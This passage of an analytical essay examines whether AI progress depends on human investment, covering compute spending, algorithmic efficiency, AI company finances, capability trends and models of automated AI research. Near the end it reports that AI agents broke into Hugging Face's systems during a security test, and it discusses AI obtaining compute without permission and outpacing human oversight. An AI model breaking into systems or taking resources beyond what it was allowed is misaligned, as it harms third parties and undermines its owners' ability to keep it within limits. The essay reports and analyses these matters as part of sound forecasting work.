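However, the search is only rough evidence. The author judged the graphs by eye and does not say how many of the pauses had an outside cause. If there were only a handful, finding no full recovery among them would not show that recoveries are rare. Most of the graphs also track technologies that people kept paying for, so they contain few examples of a funder leaving and later returning.

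## AI progress and the money spent on computing power

Funders have cut support for artificial intelligence twice and restored it both times. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government then supported AI research at only a few universities. In the United States, DARPA declined to renew a five-year programme on speech understanding when it ended in 1976, and in the late 1980s it cut the AI work in its Strategic Computing Initiative. Around the same time, companies stopped buying specialised computers for AI because ordinary ones could do the same work for less money, and many firms that sold AI software closed.

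Research slowed in the areas that lost funding and continued in others. IBM paid for work on statistical speech recognition through much of the 1970s. Chess programs kept getting stronger, and one beat the world champion in 1997. In 1986 a small group of researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that companies still use to train neural networks, and three years later a team at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten postcodes. None of this needed a project like Apollo, which is evidence against strong buy-in. But neural networks achieved far more after about 2010, when researchers could run them on fast graphics chips whose development video-game players had paid for.

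### The current surge

The compute (amount of calculation) used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these two rates would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed growth. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the growth therefore came from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

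Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, do much of the spending. *America's $1T AI Gamble* (Apricitas, 2026) estimates that they put about $370 billion into buildings and equipment in 2025, and other counts exceed $400 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and that they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. These totals include warehouses and offices as well as AI data centres.

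Estimates of AI's share of the economy depend on what they count. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts it at about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, this estimate includes only investment within the United States, and only computer spending above its earlier trend. The research firm TS Lombard forecast about 2% for 2026, according to Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a figure near 3%, but it compares worldwide AI spending with American GDP. American spending averages 3.63% of GDP through 2032 in a Brookings scenario summarised in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

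Even the lowest of these figures is twice the 0.4% of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached at their peaks. On Fitzgerald's figures, each of the four companies plans to spend at least that share of American GDP in 2026, although some of the money goes abroad or to other uses. A single company's AI programme therefore counts as a large project. Recent AI progress cannot show whether technology advances without large projects, but if the spending stops, AI will be a good test of whether progress stalls.

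### More compute or better algorithms

Money for chips explains only part of the progress, because better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the two effects with a model of this form:

capability = k ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute, k measures how much capability rises when compute grows by a given proportion, and b rises as algorithms improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, better algorithms have raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k) would. When k is estimated from Meta's first LLaMA models, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, so algorithms become about five times as efficient each year. Using LLaMA 2 instead gives a fourfold yearly gain, with a 95% interval from no gain to tenfold. A second method gives fourfold or eightfold, depending on the model family.

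The table combines such figures with fivefold yearly growth in compute. It measures shares in doublings, so if compute and efficiency both rose fivefold, each would account for half of the progress.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress from more compute |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2 times | 70% |
| 4 times | 54% |
| 8 times | 44% |
| 10 times | 41% |

The estimated rate of efficiency gains is slower over a longer period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-examines an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Compute grew roughly ten-millionfold over a similar period, so it would account for a little over 60% of the progress. The paper also cites a critic who thinks the efficiency estimate may be about ten times too high.

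#### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual improvements. They removed or replaced one component at a time in a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding improvements from other research, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

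Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. As Gundlach and colleagues trained larger models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a stricter one. When they extrapolated to 2023 budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7.

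This makes the usual split between compute and algorithms misleading. Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer, but budgets keep growing. Algorithms will seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage keeps growing, but they won't improve at all when measured against an early transformer. If budgets stopped growing, the apparent gains would stop too, so progress may depend more on spending than the table suggests.

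However, the study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, while leading models have many billions. The study also stops at 2023, before companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to train models to see which ideas work. Final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on research compute, according to a March 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A funding cut would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, though nobody knows by how much. Inventing backpropagation and the transformer took little compute by today's standards, and most of the spending came later, when they were used at scale.

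Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) argued that progress was too closely correlated with growing compute to be a self-sustaining loop. The correlation is real, but a self-sustaining loop could also produce it if better models attract the funding for more compute, which in turn leads to better models.

### Limits to further growth

Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year if the world's supply of chips grows much more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers have increased their compute faster by taking a larger share of the supply. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Two years later it had the equivalent of 1.7 million, which is about fourfold growth each year. By then OpenAI and its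 rival Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute.

Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even with better chips. If that spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

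Longer training runs have also helped, but developers will soon have little reason to lengthen them further. Epoch AI finds that the time companies spend training a leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies used more chips to make up the difference.

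Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to complete a project. It also expects investors to wait for evidence of returns before they commit hundreds of billions of dollars more. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The scaling that took about six years after the release of ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years, and models would have no large new supply of human-written text to learn from.

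The philosopher Toby Ord has a further reason to expect a slowdown, based on the newer methods. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though not in 2026, because some gains are still on the way. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already expanded this training about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold expansion would multiply the total cost by about a million. Companies can also let a model work longer on each problem, but they pay for that every time someone uses it.

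Ord's argument is strong against assuming that the growth of 2024 and 2025 will continue. It is weaker as a forecast of capabilities, because researchers may find a cheaper method, as they did when reinforcement learning became useful.

### Whether the money is running out

In 2026, supply shortages seem to have limited the surge more than a lack of willing funders. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. Epoch AI says the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% during the year, which is unlikely if customers were leaving.

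The four big technology companies are running out of spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026 they invested $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion their businesses generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Google and Meta have stopped buying back their shares. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

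To keep increasing their investment at this pace, the companies will have to borrow more or earn more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Lenders can cover a gap of that size for a while, but they would probably stop if AI revenue disappointed them. The surge in spending could then end much as Apollo's did, before the technology reached any limit.

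#### AI revenue and the next round

However, revenue from AI may continue to fund this spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes one developer's finances in unusual detail. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion. That spending therefore fell from about twice its revenue to about half.

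Most of the $80.7 billion loss in the headline came from accounting charges that arose largely because Anthropic had become more valuable. The blogger Zvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months. Customers had begun to pay for compute that investors previously funded, which counts against the premise that an advance does not make the next payment larger.

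The most recent figures call for some caution. Companies must have their annual accounts audited before a share offering, but they may publish half-year figures without an audit. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is not in the filing; the company gave that figure separately to prospective investors. Zvi puts the growth over the previous quarter at 45%, well below the pace earlier in the year, although he expects growth to speed up again. The company also warns that it depends heavily on a small number of customers.

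Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its past ones. IBTimes UK reports that the company has promised to spend at least $265.6 billion on computing and infrastructure by June 2030. That is about $66 billion a year, roughly equal to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Zvi puts its total commitments near $800 billion. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic much of its compute and have both invested in the company, so part of what they receive from it may be money they put in.

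Revenue would also have to rise 3.5-fold a year if training costs keep rising at that rate and stay a fixed share of revenue. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that, but to keep up for four more years it would have to rise from about $67 billion a year to $10 trillion, almost a third of current American GDP. AI revenue can probably pay for several more increases in compute, but it cannot support another decade of fivefold yearly growth in compute unless AI also makes the whole economy grow much faster.

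### A steady rise in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without the reasoning method improved by only 6 points a year.

The best score rose from about 137 in September 2024 to 150 a year later. It then reached 166 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gain was about 13 points in the first year and 16 in the second. Each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so this is at most weak evidence of acceleration.

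The steady rise fits the Rosetta Stone model, in which capability depends on the logarithm of compute and so rises steadily when compute and efficiency both grow exponentially. It also resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding that research effort on computer chips had to keep growing to maintain a constant pace of progress. By late 2026 the index had neither stalled nor accelerated sharply. But spending grew quickly throughout the period, so the steady rise does not show what would happen without that growth.

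The change of pace in 2024 is harder to attribute to money. Training compute had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the index began to rise more than twice as fast when reasoning models arrived. A new method seems to have made compute more useful, although reasoning models also use more of it to answer each question. Data on the training of leading models have been scarce since early 2025, so the growth of compute might have changed without anyone noticing.

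The faster pace may not apply to everything AI can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration in three measures but none in a fourth, which requires a model to write working code within five attempts and without outside tools. This may be because developers had not trained their models for such conditions. Interconnects argues that developers treat public tests as goals and buy training data that closely resembles them. If so, the index partly measures which skills companies have chosen to pay for.

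### What would show a stall

If companies kept their training budgets flat, compute would still grow by about 49% a year as long as chips kept improving at their recent rate. The table uses the Rosetta Stone model to estimate roughly what would happen to the index. It assumes that the present 14 points a year come from fivefold growth in compute and a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The last column also assumes that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, which might happen if algorithmic progress depends on scale and experiments.

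| Yearly growth in training compute | Index points a year if algorithms keep improving | Index points a year if algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 | 14 |
| 2.5 times (recent growth in chip sales) | 11 | 8 |
| 1.5 times (flat budgets, better chips) | 8 | 3.5 |
| None | 6.5 | 0 |

Under the buy-in model, progress should stall once spending levels off, with the index rising by perhaps 3 or 4 points a year. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year for several years on flat budgets, the model would be wrong about AI. A rise of 8 points a year would be a clear slowdown but would still outpace the progress of non-reasoning models. Each score has an error of about three points, so telling 8 points a year from 14 would take roughly two years of results.

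If AI progress slowed while training compute was still growing fivefold a year, that would suggest that the methods had reached their limits. If companies cut their budgets first and the price of renting chips fell, a loss of funding would be the better explanation. If prices stayed high while construction fell behind schedule, the cause would be a supply shortage. A company might also hold back a finished model for safety reasons, in which case the best public score would understate technical ability.

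A loss of funding would take time to show up in the index. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so those that companies paid for in 2026 will open around 2028. Even if investment fell sharply in 2027, new capacity would keep arriving for a year or more, and the index might not slow until 2029.

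## Whether AI that does research would remove the need for human investment

In the buy-in model, progress stops when people stop paying researchers. That would be less true if AI systems could do the research. A company that had paid for a data centre could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allowed, and better software would let the same computers run more. Each such advance would add researchers, and the company would only have to keep paying for electricity and upkeep.

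The AI workforce could be very large, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that a company with enough computers to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. The copies might be slow at first. If an AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

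### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. It could write better software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. For each loop, the note estimates r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The last column below follows from the descriptions of the loops and is not part of Forethought's analysis.

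| Loop | r | Chance that this loop alone accelerates progress | What somebody would still have to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | Running existing computers |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | Manufacturing the new chips |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | Factories, robots and raw materials |

Forethought's estimate for chip technology starts with past research spending, which suggests an r of about 5. Forethought assumes that human thought made up 60% of that research input, which reduces r to 3. It then roughly doubles r because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because the easy discoveries are running out. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots takes r above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

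The r values add when several loops run together. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology an r of 0.5, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, with an r of 1.2. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% for all three loops. These figures allow for the loops failing together. If extra intelligence adds little to research, for example, all three will be weak. If the loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that software or chip technology was strong enough to accelerate alone.

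Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and its probabilities are judgements rather than measurements. They also leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow AI down, a large omission here because the buy-in model is about whether people decide to pay. The software loop is the most serious challenge to the buy-in model because it needs the least new money. A government or a board of directors could more easily stop the chip production loop, which would need enormous construction projects.

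### How r determines the pace

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But once AI does the research, doubling the software also doubles the amount of research that the same computers can do in a day. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. The table compares an r of 0.7 with an r of 1.5, assuming that the first doubling takes 30 days and that nobody adds any computers.

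| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.35 times | 0.79 times |
| First five doublings (days) | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 |
| Time to improve 32-fold | 296 days | 100 days |
| Time to improve 1,000-fold | 4.4 years | 131 days |
| Long-run result | Slower and slower growth | Blow-up after 145 days |

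Research gets harder in both cases, but at r = 1.5 the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The blow-up would not actually happen, because there is a limit to what computers of a fixed size can do, and r must fall to zero as software approaches it. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

The slower case is also a problem for the buy-in model. With r at 0.7, there is no runaway growth, but software still improves 32-fold in less than ten months on a fixed stock of computers. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also depended on growing budgets and better chips. If they are right, the stall that the buy-in model predicts could come about a year after investment in computers stopped.

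### Estimates of r for software

Economists can estimate r before AI does any research by comparing the growth of software performance with the growth of human research effort. For example, if software performance doubled seven times while cumulative research effort doubled five times, r would be 1.4.

That is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimates for other software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of practice that game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

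Eth and Davidson adjust these numbers in both directions. Most of the data measure how efficiently a system reaches a given level of performance, so they miss new abilities and improvements that developers add after training. Allowing for those gives an r of between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which would not be true if the stock of computers were fixed, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

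The adjustments are guesses, and they are larger than the gap between the estimates and 1. The data make an r near 1 plausible but do not show whether r is above or below 1. A 50% chance of acceleration is a reasonable summary of this evidence.

The adjustment for fixed computing power may also be too small, since most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues studied appeared only as models grew. Eth and Davidson accept that this is possible, but note that experiments need less computing power as software improves, and that researchers can often predict how large models will behave from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, small experiments are a poor guide to methods that help only at large scale.

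Another obstacle is that training a new model takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, for example, developers could finish training in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the new model. Progress could then accelerate as long as each run could be shorter than the last, although every generation would have to give up some improvement for speed.

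### Diminishing returns over many doublings

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that AI researchers would run out of easy discoveries just as human ones do. They might learn faster and remember more, but the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Drug research illustrates how far returns can fall. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

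The software loop can accelerate progress despite diminishing returns, which r already includes. At r = 1.5, progress accelerates even though each doubling takes about 60% more research than the last. Thorstad has a better argument about how long this can continue. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring a general law of self-improvement from Alan Turing's success early in computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Estimates of r have a similar weakness, because they come from about a decade of data but have to hold for many further doublings.

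Eth and Davidson agree that r will eventually fall below 1, but they see no reason why that should happen just after AI reaches human ability, since humans are probably not close to the highest possible intelligence. Thorstad answers such arguments by saying that accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders have to show that r would stay high. He is right that they have not shown this. But a 1,000-fold improvement takes only ten doublings, so even a fairly short period of acceleration could matter a lot.

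Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing capacity. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein structures. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good reason not to describe a 1,000-fold improvement in software as a 1,000-fold increase in intelligence. His objection is less of a problem for r, because Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when AI can do twice as much intellectual work, however intelligent each copy is.

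### Work that AI cannot speed up

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. If AI does some of them very quickly, the others limit the pace. In his main example, overall output is a harmonic mean of the tasks, a kind of average that depends mostly on the slowest ones. When AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks, the speed of research then rises by a factor of

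1 / (share of the budget that went to all the other tasks)²

If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people, infinitely good machines make research only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also takes over a quarter of the human work, the limit rises to 4 times. It rises to 9 times if AI takes over half of that work, and to 225 times if it takes over nine tenths. The last few tasks that still need people therefore affect the speed of research far more than how well AI does the rest.

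Evidence from hundreds of scientific and technical fields supports this strong form of bottleneck, although it compares researchers on the same team, not machines. Jones adds that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

Jones accepts that AI could enormously speed up some fields, such as software design, where thinking is nearly the whole job. AI research, however, also requires computers for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing made up the other two thirds and limited research as strongly as in Jones's example, infinitely good AI researchers would make progress only 2.25 times as fast.

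This calculation probably exaggerates the bottleneck, because better software would also allow more experiments on the same computers. The important unknown is how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure this using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing was inconclusive.

AI may also create work that slows its own progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as companies add AI agents and computing power, the agents lose more information and repeat more of one another's work. On this view, AI becomes central to its own development, but progress stays closer to linear than exponential.

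#### Limits on working in parallel

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, derives a condition for runaway growth from a similar point. In standard models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell thinks there is a ceiling on how many can do useful work at any given time. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers need a way to divide up the work and learn from one another's results. At the ceiling, adding researchers would no longer speed up progress, so λ in the growth equation would fall to zero.

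Better technology can raise the ceiling, for example through faster chips or software that coordinates teams of agents. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, an r above 1 still leads to an explosion, as in the usual result. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

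An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion in Trammell's model. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, and is mainly unsure when. AI copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, so the ceiling may jump when they replace people. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

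Nobody seems to have measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents stop helping. The experiment would cost little compared with the amount of money that depends on the result.

### An AI still has to pay for its computers

J. Storrs Hall made an economic objection in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). An AI can spend no more on improving itself than it has left after paying for hardware, power and space. Hall assumed that about 30,000 researchers were improving AI at the pace of Moore's law. One more researcher of human ability would make almost no difference, so a single AI that worked only on itself would hardly improve. It would do better to take a job as an accountant and buy new computers with its salary.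 Even if it became good at designing chips, Intel would be improving too, so buying chips would still be better.

This argument is strong against the idea that one isolated program could suddenly outgrow the world economy, but much weaker against an AI company, which can run very many copies of its AI, sell some of their work and buy the chips it needs. Hall also considered a version of this case, in which all 30,000 researchers resign and use their salaries to rent computers for AI replacements. Falling hardware prices and better software would then raise the replacements' combined effort about 3.3-fold a year, reaching that of about five billion people within ten years. He considered this an upper limit.

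Recent progress suggests that the limit was too low. At recent rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, the effective computing power a fixed budget buys grows about sixfold a year, although computing power is not the same measure as Hall's human equivalents.

Hall's point about cost still holds, because computers that run AI researchers cannot serve paying customers at the same time. Companies have been willing to give up that revenue. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own programming work had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how quickly the research input can grow within an already approved budget, but not that AI can cover its own costs, since people chose to use the computing power this way.

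### How strong the feedback was in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had begun to hand over some research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design its own successor without help. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure needs independent confirmation because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

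Jones's model helps explain how AI could lead so much research without speeding it up to a similar degree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, the people checking it became the bottleneck. The increase in code therefore overstates the increase in useful research.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself, with human labour and computing power held constant. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

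r × a × b > 1

Here a is the proportional rise in research productivity for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and b is the number of points that better algorithms add. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They set b at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then requires a to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

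They roughly estimate that a has been 9% since AI agents that write code arrived. This makes the product about 0.6, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity about 1.5-fold, but productivity would have to double to keep up with the growing difficulty. If progress is proportional to research effort, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last unless people added more researchers or computers.

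The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in one survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain from a newer model. Cunningham and colleagues find these numbers hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear, so *a* may be approaching the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms as a whole become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began running many AI agents, which would lower r again.

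Another of their methods gives a less dramatic result. It estimates *a* by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor for how much extra capability is worth compared with extra copies. Estimates of that factor from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend more than half of their research budgets on running AI researchers before *a* reached 15%. The companies have not published this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

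All of this concerns acceleration without additional money. Cunningham and colleagues exclude the feedback from AI revenue to investment from the calculation because they expect it to work more slowly, but it could still add to any acceleration.

Any acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI may become much better at tasks that a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster, without improving as much at other work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient.

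In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's contributors call the calibration very loose and only a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

It may be hard to tell from the pace of progress alone when the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to *k* in Fermi's reactor. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of progress. It could rise above 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because investors are spending more.

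### Whether people could still withhold the money

AI companies withheld computing power from their own projects in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

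These pauses support one part of the buy-in model, because people stopped projects that were valuable and technically able to continue. This counts against the claim that competition makes AI progress inevitable, at least while companies control the computers.

The August pauses were too short to show whether progress stalls without investment, since a few weeks of lost training would be hard to detect in an index with an error of three points. The companies also kept investing in data centres during the pauses, so any delay in training left them with more computing power to use later.

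According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by a single AI developer would only change who leads. It wants a system to let developers in several countries slow down together and check that the others are too. Without such a system, each company can withhold its own money but has a reason to keep spending if its rivals do. Under the buy-in model, a technology stalls only if all of its important funders leave.

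Control over spending is also less useful if AI can obtain computing power without permission. OpenAI's August pause followed a July security test in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall thought it unlikely that AIs running on stolen computers could devote more than a tenth of their resources to research. But he was estimating how much such systems could devote to research, while the incident concerned whether their owners could keep them within set limits.

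People were still doing or supervising the research during all of these pauses, so they had time to notice a problem and decide what to do. Automated research might leave them much less time. In the example with r = 1.5, software improves about 19-fold in the first three months, so a board that met quarterly would be considering a very different system at each meeting.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a future in which people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 employees do the work of 10,000 or more. In that future, AI would supply most of the research input, and people would still decide what to fund. Runaway growth would remain possible because people could approve every step.

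The software loop would also make continued research the default. Apollo needed a new vote in Congress every year, and without one the work would have stopped. If a company already owned its computers and had automated its research, the research would continue until the company decided to turn the computers off or give them other work.
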